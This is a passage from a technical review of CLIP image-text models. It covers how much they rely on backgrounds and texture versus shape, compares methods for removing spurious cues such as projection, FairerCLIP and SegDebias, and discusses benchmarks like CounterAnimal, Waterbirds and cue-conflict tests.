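Agarwal and colleagues identified the image regions that were important to the label CLIP chose and compared them with an automatic outline of the foreground. CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove 6.23% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.26% on hard ones. The paper doesn't state clearly that these are shares of errors, but its categories would otherwise add up to more than the total error rate. If so, background-driven errors would affect 2.0% of easy and 3.4% of hard photographs, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two groups.

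Most of the other errors were confusions between classes that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. GPT-4o classified about 60% of all errors on CounterAnimal this way.

These figures probably understate the effect of the background, because a background can also help CLIP reach the right answer. Suppose a polar bear's body gives a cosine of 0.26 with "polar bear" and 0.27 with "brown bear", and snow adds 0.02 to the "polar bear" score. CLIP is then right in snow and wrong on grass. The method would trace the error on grass to the bear's body and count it as a confusion between similar species, even though CLIP would have been right if there had been snow. Agarwal and colleagues show a water ouzel, a bird of fast streams, that CLIP classified correctly from the water around it. Their count of errors leaves out correct answers like this one.

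The cut-outs include this kind of help, which may be why they suggest a larger effect. Neither study supports attributing the whole gap to reliance on backgrounds, but researchers still use CounterAnimal to test for that reliance. *SwordBench* (2026) cites the drop as evidence that CLIP relies partly on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) uses the photographs to train classifiers on pairs such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, with each bird on only one background, and then swaps the backgrounds. If the swap moves ptarmigans from snow to grass, it also changes their plumage.

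### Changing only the background

Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR (Controlled Variants) to vary the background while holding the object constant. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to put each object into 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the resulting 33,000 pictures than on the originals.

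The effect varied widely between classes. Accuracy hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. Some backgrounds consistently led CLIP to particular answers. When the background was railway tracks, for example, its most frequent answers included "locomotive" and "freight car", whatever the object was.

The background caused 15.6% of the errors on these pictures, about twice the share on CounterAnimal. Shrinking the object as well raised the share to 33.9% and lowered accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0%. The share varied little with training data, ranging from 15.7% to 17.1% across four ViT-L/14 models trained on different datasets.

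The 23.8 points include any damage from the editing. Agarwal and colleagues prompted Emu2 to leave the object intact, but they report no control in which it redrew the original background. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) found in *ObjectCompose* that some earlier editing methods distorted the object. Artefacts could also make the background seem more influential than it is in a real photograph. *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) reports that filling in part of a picture with a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, shifts a vision encoder's attention towards the filled-in region.

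*ImageNet-E* (2023) does include a control. It uses a diffusion model to edit photographs of animals, and one condition adds noise to the picture and removes it again without aiming to change the background. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Loss, background regenerated | Loss, random background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 80.0% | 4.9 | 20.1 |
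| Fine-tuned CLIP | 93.7% | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 95.4% | 0.8 | 11.0 |

Editing alone accounts for about a quarter of zero-shot CLIP's loss. If editing caused a similar share of COVAR's 23.8-point drop, most of the drop would still come from the new backgrounds. That would be much more than the 6.5 points from the cut-outs, but the two figures measure different things, because COVAR puts objects in places where they rarely appear, while CounterAnimal uses places where people photographed the animals.

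### Is CLIP more dependent on backgrounds than supervised classifiers?

Wang and colleagues chose CounterAnimal's backgrounds because they hurt a CLIP model, which biases the comparison with supervised classifiers. They then repeated the selection with a supervised ResNet-50 and called the result CounterAnimal-I. On this version, the ranking reversed, with an average drop of 21.9 points for supervised classifiers and 15.7 for CLIP models.

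The averages cover different mixes of architectures. The next table compares OpenAI's CLIP models with supervised classifiers of the same or similar design, and gives the drop in points:

| Architecture | CounterAnimal, CLIP | CounterAnimal, supervised | CounterAnimal-I, CLIP | CounterAnimal-I, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
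| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

CLIP has a disadvantage of 6 to 8 points on CounterAnimal, while the supervised models have one of only 1 to 3 points on CounterAnimal-I, except for ResNet-50, the architecture used for the selection. But supervised classifiers also start with higher accuracy because they trained on these labels. Among models with about 85% accuracy on CounterAnimal's easy group, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 still lost 5 points more than the supervised ViT-B/16. Among those with about 82%, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and the supervised ResNet-50 lost almost the same amount.

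*ImageNet-E* compares CLIP with a supervised ViT-B on random backgrounds chosen without regard to either model's errors. Beyond the loss from editing alone, these backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 15 points for zero-shot CLIP, 16 for fine-tuned CLIP and 10 for the supervised model. Fine-tuning brought CLIP's accuracy on the original photographs close to the supervised model's, so unfamiliar labels can't explain the difference. One family of edited pictures and one pair of encoders are too little to show that CLIP models in general depend more on backgrounds. But none of these comparisons suggests that training on captions has made CLIP much less dependent on them.

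## Can a spurious cue be described in words and removed from the model's representation?

CLIP represents text and images in the same space, so a user can describe a background in words and look for the matching direction in an image's embedding. Deleting that direction requires no retraining and, in the simplest version, no example images. In Wu and Cai's comparison, this raised the worst-group accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 61.4% but lowered it on CelebA from 72.8% to 71.1%.

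### A direction from two sentences

Suppose the text encoder embeds "a photo with a water background" and "a photo with a land background". Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels what the sentences share and leaves a vector *v*, which estimates the spurious direction. The matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{v^{\top}v}$$

then removes it, where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying an embedding by *P* subtracts its component along *v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. To remove several cues at once, the user makes their directions the columns of a matrix *A* and uses $P = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$.

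An invented example in two dimensions shows when this works. The first number of each embedding describes the bird (positive for waterbirds) and the second describes the background (positive for water). A landbird on water has the embedding (−0.6, 0.8). The sentence for "waterbird" is at (0.6, 0.8) and the one for "landbird" at (−0.6, −0.8), because the text encoder links each kind of bird to its usual surroundings. The picture's score with "waterbird" is −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28, and its score with "landbird" is −0.28, so the model gives the wrong answer. The table shows what happens after removing three different directions:

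| Direction removed | Score, waterbird | Score, landbird | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | −0.28 | waterbird (wrong) |
| (0, 1), background only | −0.36 | 0.36 | landbird |
| (0.28, 0.96), mostly background | −0.28 | 0.28 | landbird |
| (0.6, 0.8), bird and background | 0 | 0 | none |

Removing the last direction makes the task impossible. The direction is parallel to the line between the two class sentences, so both sentences project to zero and no picture can match either one. A real text encoder could produce a direction close to this one, since the word "waterbird" contains "water" and the difference between the two background sentences may resemble the difference between the two class sentences.

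Partial entanglement is also harmful. A landbird on land, at (−0.6, −0.8), starts with a score of 1 for "landbird". Removing the pure background direction lowers this to 0.36, because the land background contributed to the score. Removing the slightly tilted direction lowers it to 0.12, so even weak evidence for the wrong class elsewhere in the picture could change the prediction.

*P* is symmetric, so applying it to the picture's embedding gives the same scores as applying it to the sentences' embeddings, unless the model then rescales the results to length 1. Rescaling the picture's embedding can't change which class scores highest, because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor, but rescaling the sentences' embeddings can if the projection shortened one class sentence more than the other.

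### Variations on the projection

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues proposed the projection for CLIP in 2023 under the name "biased prompts" and applied it to the label sentences. They also calibrated the projection so that sentences describing the same class with different cues, such as "a waterbird on land" and "a waterbird on water", end up close together. The calibration protects against a poorly estimated direction because it uses several pairs of sentences that name both the class and the cue.

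In both versions, the user must supply the cue. RoboShot, which Adila and colleagues proposed in the same year, gets it from a language model instead. A language model can list likely cues for a task, such as water for waterbirds, but it cannot identify which of them a particular encoder relies on.

TIE, a method presented at ICLR 2025, translates image embeddings along directions taken from text. In the two-dimensional example, translation would subtract a fixed amount, such as 0.8, from the background coordinate of every picture with water in it. The landbird on water would move to (−0.6, 0), as it does under projection. But a picture with a small pond, at 0.4 on the background axis, would overshoot to −0.4, whereas projection would set it to zero. Translation preserves the differences between pictures along the direction, which helps if the direction also carries some information about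 the bird. Pictures on land have to move the opposite way, so the method also needs an estimate of which background each picture has.

BendVLM, another method in Wu and Cai's comparison, adjusts the label sentences separately for each picture. It removes directions estimated for that input, then makes the sentences equally similar to reference images from the different groups.

### FairerCLIP

A single direction can miss a cue altogether. Suppose that lakes lie at one end of an axis, seas at the other and land in the middle. The average water picture then looks like the average land picture, and subtracting one from the other gives nothing to remove. Dehdashtian and colleagues designed FairerCLIP to handle such non-linear patterns. It trains two small functions that convert CLIP's image and sentence embeddings into new ones, $Z_I$ and $Z_T$, and leaves CLIP itself unchanged. The functions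 maximise

$$\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Y)-\tau_I\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,S)+\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,Y)-\tau_T\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_T,S)+\tau_z\,\mathrm{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

where *Y* is the class, *S* is the cue, and Dep measures statistical dependence. Dep is zero when two quantities are independent and grows with any relationship between them, linear or not. The objective therefore rewards embeddings that reveal the class, penalises embeddings that reveal the cue, and keeps images aligned with their sentences. The three values of τ set how much the second, fourth and fifth terms count.

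When one function is held fixed, the best choice for the other can be solved for exactly, so training alternates between the two. Training took 32 seconds on Waterbirds and 222 seconds on CelebA, compared with 1,202 and 20,602 seconds for the adapter method of Zhang and Ré.

When labels are missing, FairerCLIP uses CLIP to assign provisional ones by comparing each training image with sentences about the class and sentences about the cue. After every round, the method predicts the class labels again from the improved embeddings. It keeps the original cue labels because later embeddings contain less and less information about the cue. On CelebA, updating the class labels raised worst-group accuracy from 81.1% to 86.1%.

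This approach depends on CLIP recognising the cue. Dehdashtian and colleagues also used images with cue labels to choose the settings, so the approach isn't entirely free of labels.

The FairerCLIP paper also tests a cue that it considers truly related to the class, with "high cheekbones" as the class and sex as the cue. An ordinary linear probe on ViT-L/14's features was 84.8% accurate, but it recognised high cheekbones at rates that differed by 14 percentage points between men and women. FairerCLIP reduced the difference to nearly zero and was still 83.8% accurate. Both methods trained with true labels, so the test shows that information about cheekbones and sex can be separated, but it doesn't show that a description in words is enough to separate them.

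### Naming the object instead of the cue

Wu and Cai's method, SegDebias, avoids naming the cue by naming the object. It edits the picture in four steps:

1. A detector finds the object from a prompt such as "Photo of a bird", and a segmentation model outlines it. For hair, a model that divides faces into parts supplies the outline.
2. The method masks the object and embeds what remains.
3. It changes the remaining area slightly until its embedding is about equally similar to every class sentence. The changes minimise the squared differences between the cosines and stop when the largest difference is below 0.001, which takes less than 70 milliseconds on average.
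4. It puts the object back, and CLIP classifies the edited picture.

The user doesn't have to know whether the misleading feature is water, trees or a boat. But the method can't remove a cue that is part of the object. It also assumes that a neutral background stays neutral once the bird is back in the picture, which isn't guaranteed because attention mixes information between patches.

Balancing the background also accounts for only part of the gain. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, putting the bird on a random noisy background raised worst-group accuracy from 45.3% to 64.3%, and the full method raised it to 71.6%.

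### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Wu and Cai compared these methods on ViT-L/14. The FairerCLIP row gives its results without training labels:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Projection | 61.4% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Calibrated projection | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |
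| BendVLM | 64.3% | 82.1% | 70.9% | 84.2% |
| SegDebias | 71.6% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| FairerCLIP | 78.1% | 85.1% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

All five methods helped on Waterbirds, but two of them slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA. This difference makes sense if CLIP hardly uses gender to judge hair colour, as Yang and colleagues concluded. Removing gender then wouldn't help much, and any error in the estimated direction would only do harm.

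FairerCLIP's lead over calibrated projection depends on the encoder. With ResNet-50, Dehdashtian and colleagues measured accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group at 74.8% for FairerCLIP and 74.0% for calibrated projection, up from 39.6% without either. On CelebA, calibrated projection scored 82.2% and FairerCLIP 80.4%. Calibrated projection can therefore match FairerCLIP using only sentences, while FairerCLIP trains on the benchmark's images, but it fell 9 to 10 points behind with ViT-L/14.

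SegDebias also performed worse on smaller encoders. It raised ViT-B/32's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 41.5% to 50.2%, but lowered its average accuracy from 69.1% to 61.1%. With ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, while the average fell by 5 points.

Projection can increase the bias it is meant to remove. Dehdashtian and colleagues matched face photographs with ten sentences that describe no visible feature, such as "A photo of a criminal person", and measured how unevenly the results represented each sex. The score, which is zero for perfect balance, was 0.206 for the original ViT-L/14. Plain projection raised it to 0.349, while calibrated projection gave 0.200 and FairerCLIP 0.099. On ViT-B/32, plain projection had the opposite effect, lowering the score from 0.206 to 0.146.

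### Removing parts of the model that represent the cue

Words can also help locate the cue in the model's computations. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) splits the image embedding into contributions from attention heads and from the small networks between them. It describes the feature "location" with seven words, including "sea", "beach", "forest" and "marsh". The embeddings of these words span a small subspace. A component gets a high score for location if its contribution within that subspace correlates with the full embedding across images.

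For Waterbirds, the team chose the ten components most closely associated with location but not with birds, and replaced each one's contribution with its average over the dataset. In a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4%, and average accuracy over the groups rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the team rebuilt Waterbirds without background photographs that already contained birds.

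Replacing a component's output with its average keeps its usual contribution and deletes what varies from picture to picture. This deletes more than removing a single direction would, including any non-background information that the ten components carry. But a seven-word description only has to be good enough to rank the components, not to match the exact direction along which backgrounds vary.

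Balasubramanian and colleagues applied the method to five encoders that have no text encoder by training linear maps from their components into CLIP's space. Worst-group accuracy rose by 1 to 11 points. DINOv2, which already scored 96.7%, gained the least.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, reversed the order by first finding directions in the image embeddings and then matching words to them. They broke down ViT-B/32's embeddings of a dataset into 50 perpendicular directions. They then applied a rotation called Varimax, so that each picture had large values on a few directions and values near zero on the rest. The rotated directions tend to have a recognisable theme, such as butterflies feeding on flowers. They compared each direction with written descriptions of the object and of the background to decide which ones to leave out when rebuilding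 the embeddings.

| Embedding | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1% | 84.8% | 74.2% | 81.2% |
| Rebuilt from all 50 directions | 39.0% | 85.5% | 74.9% | 78.1% |
| Rebuilt without spurious directions | 60.7% | 89.6% | 75.1% | 82.6% |

Comparison with the middle row, which serves as a control, shows that nearly all of the gain on Waterbirds came from leaving out the background directions. The gain on the worst CelebA group was much smaller, and most of it came from the rebuilding itself. The method also raised accuracy on photographs from wildlife cameras from 6.2% to 18.8%, which is still too low for the model to be usable for that task.

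The directions need not correspond to separate concepts. Zhao and colleagues showed that CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs have preferred directions, which embeddings of random noise lack. However, their proof that Varimax finds the right directions assumes that concepts occur independently, and a spurious cue violates this assumption by definition. If nearly every duck in a collection is on water, the method may combine duck and water into one direction, and deleting that direction to remove the water would also remove the duck.

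### Using language during fine-tuning

Developers who can train the model have another option, which is to teach it to keep the object and the cue apart. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned only CLIP's final projection layers and added four terms to its usual loss. Each term has the form

$$-\log\frac{e^{\langle a_i,b_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p'}e^{\langle a_i,b_{p'}\rangle/\tau}+\sum_{q}e^{\langle a_i,b_q\rangle/\tau}}$$

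where $a_i$ is the embedding of one example, $b_p$ and $b_{p'}$ belong to examples in the same group, and $b_q$ belongs to examples in a different group. Lowering the term pulls the group together and pushes the others away. Two terms group examples by class, one for images and one for sentences. The other two also take the cue into account. For example, the image version pulls pictures of waterbirds on water together and pushes them away from waterbirds on land and from landbirds.

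This makes a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water distinct cases, which discourages the model from treating water as part of what "waterbird" means, but it doesn't delete the background from the representation. The image version requires a cue label for every picture, while the sentence version needs only a description of the cue. Yang and colleagues combined one of the two versions with the term that groups sentences by class.

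Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 23 points higher with ResNet-50 and 32 points higher with a vision transformer, at the same average accuracy. These gains can't be compared directly with gains over zero-shot CLIP, because ordinary fine-tuning can teach the model to use the background.

### Side effects

A method that improves accuracy on the worst group may harm something the benchmark doesn't test. For example, accuracy on Waterbirds can't show whether a model without its water direction can still find photographs of lakes. *SwordBench* measures one such effect by removing an attribute's direction from the representations of pictures that lack the attribute and recording how much accuracy falls. Ideally, accuracy wouldn't change. The directions come from labelled pictures and the classifiers are trained, so the results don't apply directly to zero-shot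 methods based on text. They do show that the side effect depends heavily on how the direction is estimated.

In one test on CelebA, the task was to recognise whether a person is male. The researchers removed the directions for 39 other attributes from CLIP's embeddings, one at a time. When they estimated each direction by subtracting the average embedding of pictures without the attribute from the average of those with it, accuracy on pictures without the attribute fell by 17.6 points on average. It fell by 0.2 points when they used directions from a linear support vector machine, which separates the two sets of pictures by the widest possible gap.

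This may be because attributes are correlated. In CelebA's training set, for example, 99.96% of people with a moustache are male, compared with 42% of everyone. The difference between the averages therefore includes much of what distinguishes men from women, just as (0.6, 0.8) in the two-dimensional example included the bird. The support vector machine also has to separate men with moustaches from men without them, which it can't do using gender. The difference between two sentences could have the same flaw if the text encoder associates moustaches with men.

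Removing a direction may have few side effects but also fail to remove the cue. *SwordBench* tests classifiers on photographs of cats covered by a faint watermark reading "husky". To make the classifiers sensitive to watermarks, the researchers had trained them on pictures with their own class names written on them. The word "husky" lowered accuracy by 42 points with CLIP's features and by 16 with SigLIP 2's, but had no effect with features from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. The table compares four ways of estimating a direction in CLIP. AUC is the probability that a picture with the attribute scores higher along the direction than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

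| Estimate of the direction | CelebA, AUC | CelebA, accuracy lost without the attribute | Share of watermark damage left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.2 points | 83% |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 1.2 points | 67% |
| Difference of averages | 0.85 | 17.6 points | 40% |
| Main axis of paired differences | 0.63 | 33.9 points | 0% |

The better a method removed the watermark, the worse its side effects. The last method did well on watermarks because it could compare each photograph with an otherwise identical copy. When the researchers broke up these pairs, removing the direction it found made the classifier worse than leaving it unchanged. CelebA has no such pairs showing the same person with and without each attribute. The watermark percentages are rough because the test has only 50 photographs of cats.

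Good sampling can partly make up for the lack of pairs. On Waterbirds, the researchers first estimated the background direction from randomly chosen pictures, but it varied with the kind of bird. They got a usable direction by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water. Sentences can also keep the bird the same and change only the background, as in calibrated projection.

Gains were much smaller on natural photographs than on Waterbirds. The researchers trained classifiers on CounterAnimal's easy photographs, with and without the background directions, and tested them on the hard ones. Removing the directions improved accuracy by at most 2.4 points, and with some estimates of the directions, accuracy fell. Each animal had only one kind of background in training, so the classifiers couldn't learn from the data to separate the animal from its background. Removing a direction also can't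 help with animals that are hard to recognise on any background.

### Cues that a description misses

All the methods based on a direction require someone to know the cue and name it. Yang and colleagues searched for cues with an object detector, which finds only things in its fixed vocabulary. Lighting, camera angle and image compression are hard to describe in a caption, and a text encoder may not represent them well even if the user finds the right words.

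A person also has to decide whether a cue is spurious, because accuracy figures alone can't determine this. If a model recognises yellow taxis better than other taxis, it may be using a legitimate feature of taxis, as Yang and colleagues point out.

Even a correct description of a cue can give the wrong direction for images. CLIP's image and sentence embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, and a matching pair typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. A constant offset between the regions would do no harm, because it cancels when one sentence embedding is subtracted from another. But if images of water and land differ along a different direction than sentences about them do, projecting out the sentence direction leaves much of the cue in place and removes something else. A few dozen photographs with each background would be enough for a rough check, by comparing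 the difference between their average embeddings with the difference between the sentence embeddings.

Projecting out a direction removes only the part of the cue that lies along it, even when the direction is accurate. A background can be encoded along many directions, so a classifier may still recover it from the others. Some methods therefore repeat the projection until a linear classifier can no longer detect the cue. *SwordBench* excludes these methods, partly because directions for different attributes often overlap, so each further projection risks removing more of the information the model needs.

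## Do caption-trained models rely on shape and make the errors people make?

Texture, like background, can mislead a model. On images that give one object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 follows the shape in about 60% of its decisions, compared with 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP also makes errors more like people's than most supervised classifiers do. It is less clear that training on captions explains either result.

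### The cue-conflict test

The standard test uses the images that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made in 2018. A style-transfer network combined 160 pictures that supplied shapes with 48 that supplied textures, all from 16 everyday classes. Researchers usually leave out the 80 images whose shape and texture belong to the same class, which leaves 1,200. Shape bias is then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

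where the two counts are the images on which the model names the shape's class and the texture's class.

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The first model names neither the shape nor the texture in 90% of images.

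### Error consistency

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on different images. Error consistency measures how far their errors coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{expected}}}{1 - p_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose two observers are each 80% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 68%. If they agree on 84% of images, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that when accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of responses that one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement,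 which in this example is half of them.

Kappa is harder to interpret when accuracies differ. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and a person 80%. Even if the model fails only on images that the person also got wrong, the two agree on just 85% of images. They would agree on 77% if their errors were independent, so kappa can't exceed about 0.35. A model can therefore score low because it is more accurate than people.

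### The 2021 comparison with people

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, noisy pictures and the cue-conflict images. The people completed 85,120 trials. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, and then chose one of 16 categories. The only CLIP model in the main comparison was OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The table shows averages over the 17 sets for a selection of models:

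| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL ResNeXt-101 | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 1 million | 65.8% | 0.223 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 14 million | 66.9% | 0.209 |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
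| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

CLIP had the highest error consistency with people of all 52 models, but people agreed with one another much more. Klein and colleagues put the gap between people and machines in this study at roughly 0.2. None of the models matched people's shape bias.

The gap depended on how the images had been altered. On sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures and cue-conflict images, more accurate models made errors that were more like people's, and CLIP did best among the models trained on large datasets. On sketches, it agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. On the other 12 image sets, more accurate models' errors were no more like people's.

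Small differences between models in the table mean little. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the study and found that every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, but the gap between people and models remained clear.

### Captions, data or architecture?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ResNet-50 in its captions, its 400 million images and its vision transformer, so its lead could come from any of these. The number of images alone doesn't explain it. Noisy Student, which learned from 300 million images labeled by another model, had lower error consistency (kappa) than the plain ResNet-50. Its accuracy was well above people's, which lowers the kappa it could reach, but that doesn't explain the SWSL models' results. With the ResNet-50 architecture, going from about 1 million to 940 million images raised error consistency only from 0.208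 to 0.211.

Using a vision transformer isn't enough either, since the supervised ViT-B models scored 0.209 and 0.223. To test whether CLIP simply had better labels, Geirhos and colleagues used it to relabel all of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels. This model was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50, and its errors were not noticeably more human-like.

Training a ResNet-50 with captions in the way OpenAI did also gave poor results on most of the altered images. The researchers concluded that the loss and the architecture work in combination. Their experiments did not vary captions while holding the images and the architecture fixed, so they can't isolate what the language contributes. (A later section takes up this question for robustness in general.)

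Shape bias follows a similar pattern. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, measured it for several encoders and classifiers:

| Model | Training | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 22.3% | 67.3% |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 20.8% | 71.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels, after pre-training on a larger labelled set | 45.4% | 63.7% |
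| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | CLIP | 59.8% | 83.8% |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | CLIP, then ImageNet labels | 32.1% | 82.8% |

Learning from captions made almost no difference for the ResNet-50. A transformer trained on labels already closes much of the gap between that model and CLIP's vision transformer. The remaining 14 points could come from the captions, the amount of data or the larger encoder.

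Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, reached a different conclusion about convolutional encoders. They compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet models and found a strong shape bias in CLIP's convolutional versions too. Their set includes ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, which may explain the disagreement. Model size was a poor guide to shape bias. Among models trained on 80 million LAION pairs, the bias was 63% for ViT-B/32 and 54% for the larger ViT-L/14.

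### What fine-tuning does to shape bias

The last two rows of the table show that fine-tuning on ImageNet's labels can undo much of CLIP's preference for shape. The model named the shape in about 50% of images before fine-tuning and 27% after, while the figure for texture rose from 34% to 56%. Since the share of answers matching either cue hardly changed, the model switched from shape to texture rather than just failing to recognise shapes in a harder test.

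Tu and colleagues found the same tendency across 32 fine-tuned models, whose shape bias fell to about the level of supervised models trained on extra data. They also compared seven encoders, each fine-tuned at 224 pixels and at a higher resolution. All seven had a lower shape bias at the higher resolution (31–42%, compared with 38–51% at 224 pixels), although their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was the same or slightly better.

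*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP keeps its shape bias when it is fine-tuned on ImageNet with the contrastive loss, so the ImageNet photographs may not be what reduces shape bias in other kinds of fine-tuning. Either matching pictures to sentences discourages reliance on texture, or contrastive fine-tuning changes the encoder less.

### Chat models and the effect of a prompt

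Gavrikov and colleagues also gave the cue-conflict images to chat models from 2023 and 2024, with the 16 classes as multiple-choice options. Shape bias ranged from 47.9% for GPT-4V to 73.8% for a version of InstructBLIP. The researchers concluded that chat models tend to favour shape more than their vision encoders do.

Their direct comparisons give this little support. Of 11 chat models, five had a higher shape bias than their own encoder and six had a lower one. Only four differences were statistically significant, with two in each direction:

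| Chat model | Change in shape bias from its encoder |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna 7B | +7.4 points |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | +4.2 points |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | −3.9 points |
| Emu2-Chat | −9.5 points |

The language model does affect individual answers. Error consistency between a chat model and its own encoder ranged from 0.51 to 0.79, where 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same images. The chat models the team examined also assigned almost all the probability to one answer. In LLaVA 1.6 7B, the two most probable options were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases, even though the encoder's features contain information about both.

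A user can change how much a model relies on shape or texture by asking for "the primary shape" or "the primary texture" in the image. Asking for texture usually had more effect, since the models' answers to a neutral question were already close to their answers about shape. Gavrikov and colleagues then used a language model to search for more effective prompts. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with the neutral question, and the new prompts changed it to values between about 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy. The search used the test images themselves, so the same prompts might have less effect on other images.

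Editing the image had a much larger effect. In LLaVA 1.6 7B, shuffling small patches lowered shape bias from 59.2% to 8.4%, and adding noise raised it to 89.5%, though both edits reduced accuracy. Instructions also had a limited effect on people, whose shape bias fell only from 96% to about 70% when Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues told them to ignore shape in the original experiment.

### Is the cue-conflict test fair?

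Several features of the images favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, so there is more of it to detect. The texture also carries colour and pieces of outline. The test may have biased people towards shape, because they answered by clicking icons that showed each object's silhouette.

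The textures can also be hard to identify. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the cues, agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect. Limiting the labels also affects the results. When the researchers allowed only a few labels, convolutional networks trained on ImageNet named the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30% on average, which corresponds to a shape bias of 40%. With all of ImageNet's labels available, the networks named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%, a shape bias of 16%.

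Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a test that removes one cue at a time from ordinary photographs. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shape. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept:

| Observer | Texture removed | Local shape removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 76.3% |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9% | 75.8% |
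| Supervised Swin transformer | 90.6% | 71.3% |
| Supervised ViT | 92.1% | 63.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 27.6% |

By this measure, the basic ResNet-50 depends on local shape far more than on texture. CLIP comes closest to people, but the best supervised transformers are nearly as close. When local shape was removed, a ResNet-50 with better training, still without captions, kept more than twice the share of its accuracy that the basic one did. The researchers chose the photographs mainly by how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them, so the test covers easy, typical pictures.

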